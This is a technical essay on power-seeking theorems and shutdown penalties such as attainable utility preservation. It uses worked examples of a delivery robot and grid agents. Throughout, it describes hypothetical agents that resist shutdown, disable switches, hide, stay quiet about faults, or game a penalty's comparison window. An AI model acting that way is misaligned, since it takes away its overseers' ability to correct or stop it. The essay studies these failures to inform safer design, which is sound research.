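A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions whenever θ is a member of the orbit that favors A:

- Every φᵢ·θ favors B.
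- Every φᵢ·θ belongs to Θ.
- Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different members of the orbit that favor A.

Under these conditions, Theorem 3.6 gives the majority used in the previous section, at least n to one. To prove it, suppose that k members of an orbit favor A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k different members that favor B. These n groups don't overlap, so at least n × k members favor B. For the maximizer in the table, k and n are both 2, which gives the four rows in which it survives.

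Two swaps that always turn death into survival guarantee a two-to-one majority for survival only if their results differ. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule over utilities of 1, 2 and 3 that chooses death when the ghost, cherry and apple have (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and survival for the other three orders. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's always turns death into survival, but some of the results coincide. Swapping ghost and cherry in (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does swapping ghost and apple in (2, 1, 3). The six results cover only three orders, so the rule chooses survival in three orders and death in three.

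If a modeler fixes the off state's reward at zero and makes all the others positive, the requirement that permuted parameters stay in Θ fails, because swapping the rewards of off and the workshop gives a parameter outside Θ. But Θ only has to contain the permuted parameters that the argument uses. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) rely on this by restricting Θ to goals that fit an agent's behavior in training and swapping rewards only among states that the agent never visited in training.

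The theorem guarantees a whole-number ratio, which is a lower bound. With two off states and three rooms to settle in, an optimal patient robot avoids shutdown for three fifths of the reward functions in each orbit with distinct rewards, a ratio of three to two. The theorem guarantees only one to one, because only one complete copy of the pair of off states fits into the three rooms. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the fractional ratio holds in general.

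### Deciding by expected utility

An appendix to the paper proves a result for a whole class of procedures, which avoids the slow work of checking each one separately. The result covers choices among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Let C be the set of all lotteries available to the agent. A procedure belongs to the class if its probability of choosing from a set depends only on the expected utilities of the lotteries in that set and in C, and on the number of lotteries in each. The maximizer, minimizer, noisy chooser, satisficer and random chooser all belong to the class, as does an agent that draws a few lotteries at random and takes the best of them.

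These procedures are retargetable because they disregard what the outcomes are. If we rename the outcomes and move the utilities along with the names, every lottery keeps its expected utility and so its chance of being chosen. Let φ be a swap that turns A into part of B and leaves C as a whole unchanged, and suppose that the utility function u favors A. Then

p(A | φ·u) = p(φ·A | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u) = p(φ·A | φ·u) ≤ p(B | φ·u).

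The two equalities come from renaming. The two ≤ signs hold because φ·A is part of B. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that u favors A. The two ends of the chain show that φ·u favors B.

Theorem A.13 extends this to n swaps and concludes that at least n times as many utility functions in each orbit favor B as favor A. It has three assumptions:

- Θ contains every utility function over the outcomes, so any outcome can have any number. A designer who would never consider a goal that ranks the off state low is working with a smaller Θ, which the theorem doesn't cover.
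- B contains n copies of A. Each swap turns A into a part of B and leaves the other copies in place.
- Each swap leaves C unchanged as a whole.

B must contain a copy of A, and having more lotteries than A does not guarantee this. Suppose B has two lotteries, aiming for the workshop and aiming for the storeroom, and each puts the robot in the other room 30% of the time. A has one lottery, certain shutdown. Renaming outcomes cannot turn a certainty into a gamble, so B contains no copy of A. If the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order, shutdown is best whenever its utility is 10 or 9, because the better gamble is then worth at most 7. This happens in four of the six orders, so a maximizer favors shutdown in most of the orbit.

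An agent can also use expected utility without belonging to the class. A quantilizer ranks its options by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, using a base distribution that gives each option's initial probability. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and conjecture that it extends to any base distribution in which no option in A is more likely than any option in B.

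A base distribution that favors shutdown can reverse the conclusion. Suppose it puts 90% on off and 5% on each room, and q is one half. If off has the highest utility, it fills the whole top half and the robot always shuts down. If off comes second, one room takes up 5 of the 50 percentage points in the top half, and the robot shuts down with probability 0.9. If off comes last, the two rooms take up 10 of the 50 points, and the probability is still 0.8. The robot's behavior depends on its utilities, but it favors shutdown under all of them, so it is not retargetable away from shutdown.

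### Immediate actions and later consequences

Before counting anything, the analyst has to decide which outcomes the agent's goal is about. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. At the start, the player can press up, down, left, right or jump, and pressing down makes the character descend a ladder.

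Suppose first that the reward depends only on this opening action. An agent that takes the action with the highest reward is four-fold retargetable from the down action to the others, because down can swap rewards with each of them. A simple learner that tries actions, records their rewards and settles on the best one it has found is four-fold retargetable too. It misses the best action only if it never tries it. If it explores on a tenth of its trials, the chance of this in 100 trials is at most 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%.

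Now suppose that every opening action except down kills the player. Agents that care only about the opening action still choose one of the four fatal actions under most reward functions. Agents that optimize for where they end up choose down under most reward functions, because only a living player can reach the rest of the temple.

The delivery robot can show the same reversal. Suppose it can stay in the doorway in three ways, by doing nothing, flashing its lights or sounding its horn, or it can drive away. If it stays, the technician switches it off. When its rewards depend only on the action it takes now, it stays and is switched off under three quarters of the reward functions in each orbit with distinct rewards. When they depend on where it ends up, and it is patient, it drives away under two thirds of them.

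To study later consequences in Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli look at the screen after 1,000 steps and ask whether the player has left the first room. A player who leaves can reach far more final screens, because the score, inventory and room can all vary. If an agent maximizes the reward of its final screen, the guaranteed majority for leaving is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Some players who finish on a screen that doesn't require leaving will also have left and come back, which strengthens the conclusion.

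An agent that picks a final screen at random and then plays well enough to reach it will usually leave the room. This differs from pressing buttons at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. The random chooser in the Pac-Man table picks a random destination.

Designers also rarely give each screen its own reward. A more realistic reward function has four weights, one each for the keys, swords, torches and amulets that the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, and the other three items are outside. Exchanging the key's weight with each of the others gives three swaps, so for positive weights the guaranteed majority for leaving is three to one. This is a much smaller guarantee than the same game has with a separate reward for each screen, because there are only four weights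 to permute.

### Learners that cannot explore

An agent can fail to be retargetable because it never finds the alternatives. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and never reached the first key. If rewards depend only on items, DQN receives zero at every step of training whatever the four weights are. It therefore learns the same behavior under all of them and stays in the first room. Like the chooser that always picks the ghost, it can't be made to leave by changing the weights.

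If a learner can explore a few rooms farther but stays in the first room with the key, it must value the key more than the sword outside, so exchanging their weights makes it leave. (If it can collect both, leaving is best whichever item has the larger weight, as long as both weights are positive.) Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built to explore games with rare rewards, to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

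Even for good explorers, the reward function whose four weights are all zero has to be excluded. Every permutation leaves those weights at zero, so if a learner stays in the first room when it gets no reward, no permutation can make it leave. This one case is enough to make the definition fail.

A robot that has never discovered that it can drive out of the doorway accepts shutdown under every reward function, for the same reason that DQN stays in the first room. This protection is weak because better exploration removes it. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli similarly explained that the reinforcement learning agents of the time were harmless because they could not learn the complex action sequences needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

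### Where the result does not apply

Turner and Tadepalli write that they don't see how to apply Theorem 3.6 to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They also list three situations in which their results either don't apply or give no cause for concern:

- The agent's goals match human interests. People may want a map-making robot to keep itself from being deactivated, so here the prediction can be correct and welcome.
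- The agent is retargetable over actions and not over final outcomes. They consider this less worrying but also less useful, since people mostly want agents that can achieve a variety of results.
- The agent's decision-making is not retargetable.

The last of these covers very different agents. DQN belongs here because it can't find the way out, the wired robot because its rule doesn't depend on its goal, and the quantilizer because its base distribution outweighs its goal. An agent penalized for power may also belong here, if permuting its task reward leaves the penalty unchanged.

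## Writing a penalty on power and choosing what it compares

A programmer cannot implement "penalize the agent for power" without deciding which ability the penalty measures and what it compares that measurement with. Several choices are reasonable, and the delivery robot in the doorway accepts shutdown under some of them and drives away under others.

The usual standard for success comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which introduced the word "corrigible" for agents that accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates it as five conditions. The agent must shut down when asked, have no incentive to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and have no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it. Any successors it builds must also obey shutdown commands, and it must otherwise pursue its ordinary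 goal.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that agents not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. It also replaces the button with a shutdown request of any kind. That change matters for penalties on power because a robot can do nothing while a technician presses a button, but it must act if it has to switch itself off on request.

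### Three penalties

All three penalties below compare what the agent could achieve after an action a with what it could achieve after doing nothing (∅). For a reward function R, let Q_R(s, a) be the attainable utility of R when the agent takes a in state s and then acts optimally for R.

The most direct penalty charges for a change in POWER, the average over goals defined earlier:

λ × |expected POWER after a − expected POWER after ∅|.

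The penalty weight λ sets how much the charge counts against the task reward.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, follows goals one by one instead of averaging them first. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues have the designer choose a finite list of auxiliary goals, R₁ to Rₙ, and define

Penalty(s, a) = |Q_R₁(s, a) − Q_R₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_Rₙ(s, a) − Q_Rₙ(s, ∅)|,

Scale(s) = Q_R₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_Rₙ(s, ∅),

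R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The agent then maximizes R_AUP instead of R. The auxiliary goals can be random and need not include the designers' intended goal. Turner and colleagues expect that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the intended one too, so designers who wrote the wrong reward function can still correct it. They loosely interpret λ as the designers' estimate of how wrong R might be.

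The third penalty is a revision of AUP that Turner proposed in 2020 and that readers know by its number, "equation 5". It has no auxiliary goals and tracks only the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. With V_R(s) for the best value of R attainable from s, the charge is

λ × max(expected V_R after a − expected V_R after ∅, 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)).

The reasoning is that an agent seeks power to do better on its own goal, so the penalty should track its ability to pursue that goal. A penalty based on an auxiliary goal can miss some gains in power, for example when the agent builds a helper system. The numerator leaves out the immediate reward, since otherwise the agent would be penalized for earning any reward. It also ignores decreases in ability, which lets the agent use up one-off opportunities and follow mild plans that leave it less able to pursue R. The denominator is what the agent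 gives up by doing nothing for one step. If that is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and under Turner's rule the agent should then do nothing.

### One event, several sizes

Using the uniform rewards from before, we can compare being in the workshop with being off for a robot with γ close to 1. Under a given goal, the robot can earn M per step in the workshop, where M is the larger of the two rooms' rewards, and Z per step when it is off.

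POWER averages each of these over goals and then subtracts, which gives the earlier difference of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

AUP subtracts first, takes the absolute value, and then adds the results. For a given M, the goals with Z below M contribute M²/2 to the average, and the goals with Z above M contribute (1 − M)²/2. M² averages 1/2 and (1 − M)² averages 1/6, so goals that do better with the robot running contribute 1/4 and goals that do better with it off contribute 1/12. POWER takes the difference between these contributions, which is 1/6 again, while AUP takes their sum, which is 1/3.

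The change in average attainable utility can never exceed the average absolute change, because gains and losses cancel in the first but add up in the second. The two differ whenever a change raises attainable utility for some goals and lowers it for others. Suppose the robot drives through a one-way gate from one building with two rooms to another with two different rooms. Its POWER stays at 2/3. But attainable utility falls under goals that reward the old rooms more and rises under goals that reward the new ones more, so the average absolute change is 4/15, or about 0.27. When the reward for off varies freely, AUP therefore penalizes being switched off (0.33) only slightly more than changing buildings.

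If being off is worth zero to every goal, no goal gains from shutdown, so there are no gains to offset the losses. Both measures are then 2/3 for shutdown and still 4/15 for the one-way gate. With a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot is on, the change is 1 per step.

The size of the third penalty hardly depends on how much the agent gains. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.3 for off, 0.6 for the workshop and 0.8 for the storeroom, the best value from the workshop is 7.8 and the value of off is 3, so the numerator is 4.8. From the doorway, driving away is worth 7.02 and shutdown 2.7, so the denominator is 4.32. The ratio is 1.11, or 1/γ. If we raise the reward for off to 0.77, driving away gains the robot only 0.09, but the numerator shrinks in proportion, so the ratio is still 1.11. With λ = 0.67, the penalty at the doorway is 0.74 in both cases, which is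 far too small to stop the robot from driving away when the gain is 4.32 but more than enough when it is 0.09.

### What the scaling does

Auxiliary rewards have no natural unit, and dividing Penalty by Scale removes the effect of the unit chosen. If a designer doubles every auxiliary reward, Penalty and Scale both double, so the amount subtracted from the task reward stays the same. A designer who doubles the task reward must also double λ to keep the same behavior.

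Adding a constant, however, changes the ratio of Penalty to Scale. If we add 1 to every auxiliary reward, including the one for off, the goals rank all plans as before and Penalty stays the same, but Scale grows. For the patient robot at the doorway, Penalty divided by Scale falls from 2/3 to 2/9. Turner and colleagues also let designers set Scale to the penalty for some mild reference action, which avoids this problem because that penalty doesn't change when we add a constant.

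Scaling also has a large effect on shutdown when being off is worth zero. With γ = 0.9 and many random auxiliary goals, the average attainable utility rises by 5.85 if the robot resists the technician by driving from the doorway into the workshop. It falls by the same amount if the robot is already in the workshop and presses a switch of its own. The two cases differ in Scale, which measures what the robot could attain after doing nothing. At the doorway, doing nothing leads straight to off, so the robot gets only the reward for the present step, 0.5 on average. In the workshop, it could still attain an average of 6.35 after doing nothing.

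| Action | Average change | Average after doing nothing | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist the technician | 5.85 | 0.5 | 11.7 × λ |
| Press its own switch in the workshop | 5.85 | 6.35 | 0.92 × λ |

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues use λ = 0.67 as the default. The penalty for resisting is then 7.84. If the robot's task gives a reward of 0.6 in the workshop, 0.8 in the storeroom and 0 when the robot is off, driving away is worth 7.02, which is less than the penalty, so the robot stays where it is and the technician switches it off.

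If the auxiliary rewards for off instead vary between 0 and 1 like the others, the average change at the doorway drops to 2.93 and Scale rises to 5. The charge is then 0.59 × λ, or 0.39, and the robot drives away. The task, the technician and λ are the same as before. Changing the value of being off under the auxiliary goals has changed the charge by a factor of 20. A programmer might set that value without thinking about it, when deciding what happens at the end of an episode.

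### What counts as no change

The formulas so far compare the robot's action with doing nothing at this one step. Turner and colleagues call this the stepwise inaction baseline and prefer it to two others.

A starting-state baseline compares the agent's present abilities with those it had at the start, so it penalizes the agent for changes that would happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. An inaction baseline instead uses the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. This avoids the penalty for the clock but creates a different problem. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that someone has thrown away by mistake. Without the robot, the vase would be in pieces, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot therefore does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then throwing the vase away.

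The choice matters even more when the change is a shutdown. The table gives the average change in attainable utility per step, before scaling, for the patient robot in the doorway. Being off is worth zero.

| Baseline | Technician switches the robot off | Robot drives away |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2/3 | 0 |
| Inaction | 0 | 2/3 at every step it stays on |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 2/3, once |

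Under the starting-state baseline, the robot is penalized for complying but not for escaping, because at the start it was running and could reach both rooms. The inaction baseline penalizes it for escaping and keeps penalizing it afterward, since a robot that had never acted would be off. That gives the robot a reason to treat itself like the vase, by escaping, finishing the job it escaped for, and then switching itself off to end the penalty. The stepwise baseline penalizes the escape only once, so that one penalty has to provide all the deterrence. At the next step the robot is in the workshop, where doing nothing leaves it running, so the baseline is now a running robot.

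Nayebi's version of AUP defines inaction differently, as leaving the world exactly as it is, so it compares the agent's expectations after an action with its present ones. If someone presses the switch, the world changes, and the agent can be penalized for having let it happen. This is less of a problem in his design than it would be in AUP alone, because he gives more weight to a separate term for deferring to the human. That term awards 1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 both for disabling the switch and for shutting down unasked.

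### Which direction costs something

The penalty can count all changes, only increases, or only decreases. The next table still uses the stepwise baseline and a value of zero for being off, and it includes the case where the technician asks the robot to switch itself off.

| If the robot does nothing | What it does | All changes | Only increases | Only decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It shuts down | Nothing (accepts) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
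| It shuts down | Drives away (resists) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| It stays on | Presses its own switch, unasked | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| It stays on | Presses its own switch, as asked | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| It stays on | Nothing (ignores the request) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only decreases gives the worst result, since the robot can resist shutdown without penalty. Relative reachability, an earlier method that measures how easily an agent could reach various states, counts only decreases. Turner and colleagues object that, although nobody minds if the agent becomes better able to pursue the right goal, designers must also remain able to correct it. An agent that foresees shutdown could hide somewhere in the factory without penalty, because hiding leaves it with more attainable utility than shutdown would.

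If the reward for being off varies freely, this result is weaker but in the same direction. The penalty for resisting is then 1/3 when all changes count, 1/4 when only increases count and 1/12 when only decreases count. The 1/12 comes from auxiliary goals that would have been better served by the robot being off.

Equation 5 counts only increases in power, so it penalizes resisting shutdown and never penalizes complying. It also doesn't penalize the robot for shutting itself down unasked, though the robot will still press the switch only if its task favors being off. But an agent may do serious damage without gaining any power. One reader of Turner's proposal imagined an assistant whose score for keeping a person healthy is highest if the person is dead and can no longer fall ill. Killing the person wouldn't make the assistant more powerful and would probably get it switched off. A penalty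 on all changes in power would count that loss, but a penalty on increases would not. Turner conceded that the agent might still do bad things, but replied that this was not the kind of catastrophe he was trying to rule out.

The two rows about a request show a problem with AUP as Turner and colleagues define it. When all changes count, the robot gets the same penalty for switching itself off on request as for doing so unasked, and no penalty for ignoring the request. This is because the formula compares the robot's action only with what would happen if the robot did nothing, and does not include what anyone has asked for. Designers who use AUP should therefore arrange for shutdown to happen without the robot's help, as it does when the technician has her hand on the switch.

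### The off-switch results of 2018

The first version of AUP, from 2018, came with two results about off-switches. It scores whole plans with a utility between 0 and 1, and counts every utility as zero once someone has deactivated the agent. The penalty for an action is a weighted sum of absolute changes in attainable utility, so it lies between 0 and 1 too. To scale the penalty, the designer picks a trivial action, such as making one paperclip, and measures that action's penalty, called the impact unit. The designer also sets a budget N, and AUP subtracts Penalty/(N × impact unit) from the agent's score.

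Under Lemma 4, an agent that prefers doing nothing to either disabling its switch or shutting itself off keeps both preferences after the designer adds the penalty. The proof takes one line, because the penalty is zero for doing nothing and zero or more for the other two actions. The result guarantees only that the penalty won't make a well-behaved agent misbehave.

Theorem 3 deals with an agent that would otherwise disable its switch. Let U be the additional utility, after penalties, that it expects to achieve if it isn't disabled. The theorem states that the agent leaves the switch alone whenever

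U < Penalty(disable) / (N × impact unit).

Utilities never exceed 1, so a right-hand side above 1 is enough for every goal. Turner conjectured that in real environments, cautious settings would put it far above 1 in almost every case. The theorem doesn't prove this, so the designer has to check it.

In the accompanying example, an agent stands in the leftmost of three squares and assigns a 95% probability to a human trying to switch it off. The penalty uses three goals, one for being in each square, with N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5. If the agent disables the switch, it can attain 1 on each goal instead of 0 in those 95% of cases. The penalty is 0.95, and dividing by 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9. If the agent shuts itself off, it changes what it can attain only in the other 5% of cases, and the scaled penalty is 0.1.

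More generally, if the agent expects shutdown with probability p, disabling the switch costs 2p and self-shutdown costs 2(1 − p).

| Expected chance of shutdown | Charge for disabling the switch | Charge for self-shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The penalty thus favors whatever the agent expects to happen anyway. Suppose the agent's goal is to be in the right-hand square, but it is certain to be switched off before it can get there. Disabling the switch would gain it at most 1 and incur a penalty of 2, so it lets the human switch it off.

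The example also covers an agent whose expectations turn out to be wrong. Here the agent is in its favorite square and puts the chance of shutdown at 0.1%. The human has to spend a turn taking out the switch before she can press it. When the agent sees her do this, it considers shutdown nearly certain. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment, which now leads to shutdown, rather than with the future the agent had expected, in which it stayed on. The penalty for disabling the switch therefore rises from 0.002 to about 1.9, and the agent does nothing.

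In this example, the agent had no reason to disable the switch earlier, when the penalty for doing so was only 0.002. Removing a risk of shutdown with probability p gains the agent at most p and incurs a penalty of 2p, so the penalty is at least twice the gain, however small p is.

The same arithmetic applies to any action that affects whether people will switch the agent off. Raising or lowering the chance of shutdown by ten percentage points incurs a penalty of 0.2. Turner hoped that this would make the agent avoid anything its operators might disapprove of. One critic replied that if every action other than the trivial reference action makes people a little more likely to turn the agent off, the agent can't take any of them. Turner acknowledged another drawback, which is that such an agent would do small bad things only when it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

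### When shutdown is still some steps away

If the technician is in the doorway, she has time to press the switch while the robot does nothing for one step. But if she is still crossing the yard, the robot will still be on after one idle step and able to drive away, so it can achieve almost as much on every auxiliary goal as before. A penalty based only on the next step therefore measures hardly any difference between leaving now and waiting.

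Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that shuts down unless it disables its switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal is the earlier one, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, so disabling the switch at the first step makes 1/(1 − γ) attainable. If the agent does nothing, it can still disable the switch at the second step. They calculate the attainable utility of waiting as γ/(1 − γ), so the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is 1. By their own definition of the goal, the penalty should be zero, because the agent still collects reward while it waits. Either penalty is tiny compared with the 1/(1 − γ) at stake when the agent actually shuts down, which is 250 at γ = 0.996.

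Attainable utility assumes the best possible behavior from the next step on. For a goal that rewards staying on, the best behavior after one idle step is to disable the switch. The one-step comparison therefore leaves out the shutdown that would follow if the agent did nothing throughout.

Turner and colleagues remedy this by simulating further ahead. In one simulation, the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The penalty compares the attainable utilities at the end. In the example, the agent is still running at the end of the first simulation, with 250 attainable, and is off at the end of the second, with nothing attainable. The penalty for disabling the switch is now 250 before scaling.

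This comparison requires a model of the environment, and the simulation has to run past the moment of shutdown. Turner and colleagues' planning agents look ahead to the ninth step. If the technician needed twenty steps to reach the robot, the robot would still be running in both branches of a comparison that stopped at nine, so the penalty for leaving would be almost zero.

The 2018 version made two comparisons, one immediately after the action and one at the end of a long period, and penalized the larger change. A commenter suggested that the agent could evade the later comparison by seizing control and programming itself to shut down just before the period ends, so that it would be off in both of the outcomes being compared. Turner called this case "trickier" but expected the immediate comparison to catch it, because an agent that has just seized control can immediately do more to achieve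 many goals, and for most of those goals it would be willing to cancel the automatic shutdown. He also noted that if an agent is certain to be off by the end of the period, its impact unit is zero, and his rule then makes it do nothing.

### Does a two-sided penalty make the agent cling to life?

In 2020, Turner restated the general idea as a penalty on how much an agent's actions change its power. A forum commenter objected that such an agent would not want to be shut off. Shutdown reduces the agent's power to zero, so a penalty on both increases and decreases would be very large. The commenter thought this might be acceptable, but only with some assurance that the agent could never gain enough power to resist.

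In 2018, another reader had raised a similar worry about an agent that could seize control before humans confined it to a box. The reader asked whether the agent would be penalized more for allowing the confinement than for preventing it, since confinement takes away so much ability. Turner answered that impact is measured relative to what happens if the agent does nothing, so if it would end up in the box by default, preventing that would bring a large penalty. He gave the 2020 commenter a related answer, that the problem is much smaller if the penalty counts only increases in power relative to inaction.

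The objection is correct for a penalty that compares the agent's power now with its power earlier, as the starting-state row of the baseline table shows. It fails for the penalty that Turner and colleagues define whenever the human can complete the shutdown alone, because the agent can then do nothing, which carries a penalty of zero whether the penalty counts changes in power in both directions or only one.

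It regains some force when silence would keep the agent on. Suppose the robot has noticed a fault in itself, and the technician will switch it off if she learns of it. Telling her is an action that lowers the robot's attainable utilities compared with saying nothing. A two-sided penalty therefore penalizes the report, by 0.2 for every ten percentage points of shutdown risk in the 2018 example. So a robot that doesn't resist being switched off may still have a reason to keep quiet about the fault. A penalty on increases alone doesn't penalize the report.

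### Paying for shutdown, or ranking it first

AUP penalizes resistance to shutdown. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, instead gives the agent as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from staying on, so the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines this idea in small games where one machine in ten has a reward function with a sign error. (In CIRL, a machine tries to learn from a human what it should value.) The machine always obeys a shutdown command, but the human can give one only in certain "button states", which the machine can avoid. Suppose the reward for shutting down equals the reward the machine would otherwise expect after reaching a button state. If avoiding the button state loses the machine a little reward, it goes there and the human can stop it.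 If avoiding it gains a little reward, for example because the machine can reuse the button's parts, the faulty machine stays away, and no human strategy has positive expected value. Designers could adjust the shutdown reward to make the machine exactly indifferent, but then its reward function often doesn't determine what it will do. A large fixed reward for shutting down is no better, because machines without the error would shut down too.

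An AUP agent is not indifferent to shutdown. In the example of the three squares, an agent that expected shutdown with 95% probability would never dismantle the switch for spare parts worth 0.01, since the penalty would be 1.9 and the gain at most 0.96. But if it put the chance of shutdown at 0.1%, the penalty would be 0.002 and the gain at least 0.01, so it would dismantle the switch long before anyone wanted to use it. Afterwards, doing nothing would leave the agent running, so under the stepwise baseline it would incur no further penalty for staying on.

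Nayebi avoids this by measuring the switch itself. One term in his design penalizes the agent for any change in the probability that the switch would work if someone used it, however unlikely it is that anyone will. Dismantling the switch lowers that probability from 1 to 0. This term has a larger weight than the AUP term, which has a larger weight than the task, and the gaps are wide enough that no gain on the task can make up for breaking the switch. The guarantee requires a known upper limit on the task reward, much as Theorem 3 relies on utilities that never exceed 1. Nayebi argues that some such separation is necessary. He states a result that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares's conditions in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself off or permanently replace its future rewards with a high constant, and some catastrophic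 states still earn it a positive reward.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a procedure that changes the goal itself. It can convert any goal into one that leads an agent to meet the conditions about the button, and an extension covers the condition about successors. The paper also criticizes the proof in *The Off-Switch Game* that an uncertain robot will defer to a human, because the proof assumes the robot is already trying to maximize the human's utility. AUP doesn't need that assumption, but it needs a trustworthy prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing.

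## Checking the theorems again with the penalty included

An agent penalized for power still maximizes a reward function. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues note that replacing R with R_AUP gives a new decision process. The power-seeking theorems hold for every reward function, so an analyst might apply them to R_AUP and conclude that the agent will probably resist shutdown despite the penalty.

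The theorems count permutations of a reward function, which is why *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls their model "orbital". When a penalty is included, the result depends on whether the permutations apply to the penalty as well as the task reward.

### Permuting before or after the penalty

We can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 from the Pac-Man example to the delivery robot's three outcomes. The robot makes one permanent choice among being off, being in the workshop and being in the storeroom. If it does nothing, it is shut down, and if it stays on, it receives a penalty of 6 in either room.

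Suppose the task scores are 5 for off, 10 for the workshop and 0 for the storeroom. The penalty changes them to 5, 4 and −6, so the robot shuts down. The table lists the scores in the same order under two ways of generating variants of this robot.

| Permute the task, then subtract 6 from both rooms | Choice | Subtract 6 first, then permute the scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −1, −6 | Off | 5, 4, −6 | Off |
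| 10, −6, −1 | Off | 5, −6, 4 | Off |
| 5, 4, −6 | Off | 4, 5, −6 | On |
| 5, −6, 4 | Off | 4, −6, 5 | On |
| 0, 4, −1 | On | −6, 5, 4 | On |
| 0, −1, 4 | On | −6, 4, 5 | On |

If we subtract the penalty before permuting the scores, we get an ordinary orbit with the familiar two-to-one majority for staying on. The theorem is correct about this orbit, but most of its members no longer represent a robot penalized for staying on. In the row with −6, 5 and 4, for instance, off has the score that the storeroom had after the penalty. With a penalty of 6 for staying on, a robot would have those scores only if its task gave −6 to off and 11 and 10 to the rooms, which no rearrangement of 10, 5 and 0 does. The robot the designer built has scores of 5, 4 and −6 and shuts down, and the majority among its permuted versions is not evidence that it would stay on.

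Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions in an orbit than others. They write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power under the theorems' conditions, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. A deliberately added penalty is information that could change this expectation.

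If we permute the task before adding the penalty, every variant keeps the penalty, and the agent stays on in only two of the six. A designer who wants to know what the penalty does across different tasks needs this count.

Turner and Tadepalli also define orbits for sets that a parameter can leave when permuted. Such an orbit includes only the permuted versions that remain in the set. Under this definition, the six penalized reward functions on the left form three orbits of two, because swapping the two rooms is the only permutation that stays within the set. The agent shuts down under both reward functions in two of these orbits and stays on under both in the third. A claim about "most" reward functions has to hold in every orbit, so neither outcome is favored in this sense.

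### Rewards on states, penalties on actions

The theorems also don't apply directly to R_AUP, because they assume rewards are assigned to states, whereas AUP scores each action in each state. For example, AUP penalizes the agent for driving from the doorway into the workshop, but not for being in the workshop.

This matters, for example, if the robot has its own switch in the workshop and receives a penalty of 6 for departing from what would happen if it did nothing. The task reward is again 5 for being off, 10 for being in the workshop and 0 for being in the storeroom.

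- In the doorway, driving away is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and doing nothing is worth 5, so the robot lets the technician switch it off.
- In the workshop, pressing its own switch is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and doing nothing is worth 10, so the robot stays on.

No reward function on the three outcomes alone can make both choices strict preferences. The robot presses its own switch in the workshop if being off has the highest reward, and it escapes from the doorway if one of the rooms has the highest reward. Accepting shutdown without seeking it, which Turner and colleagues want from AUP, requires scores that depend on how the robot reached its present state.

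A modeler can avoid this problem by splitting states, so that "workshop, just arrived from the doorway" and "workshop" are separate states. The penalty then becomes part of the reward for a state, and the theorems apply. But the robot passes through the arrival state only once, and Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 are about average reward over an unlimited future. A finite penalty applied once doesn't change that average, so both results give the same majority with or without the penalty, however large it is.

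Letting rewards depend on actions can also change the size of the majority. In the formal model, a robot that is off still has actions, all of which lead back to off. Suppose the robot has two actions in every state, so that in a room it can stay or go to the other room. If each pair of state and action has its own reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot can choose between two rewards when it is off. The share of reward functions under which a patient robot stays on therefore falls from 67% to 56%.

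Turner has examined the extreme case, in which utility can depend on the entire record of actions and observations. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has lost all control can still produce as many different records as one that hasn't, because each sequence of actions counts as a separate record. There is then no longer a majority of utility functions that favor avoiding shutdown. To keep that majority, a modeler has to assume that a robot's actions don't affect its reward once it is off.

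### Counting with a fixed penalty

From here on, only the task varies. The penalty still applies in the same place, but its size is now k instead of 6. Each row of the table covers two of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0, because the rooms are interchangeable.

| Utility of off | Utility of the better room | If doing nothing means shutdown and staying on costs k | If doing nothing means staying on and being off costs k |
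|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Off for every k | Off if k is below 5 |
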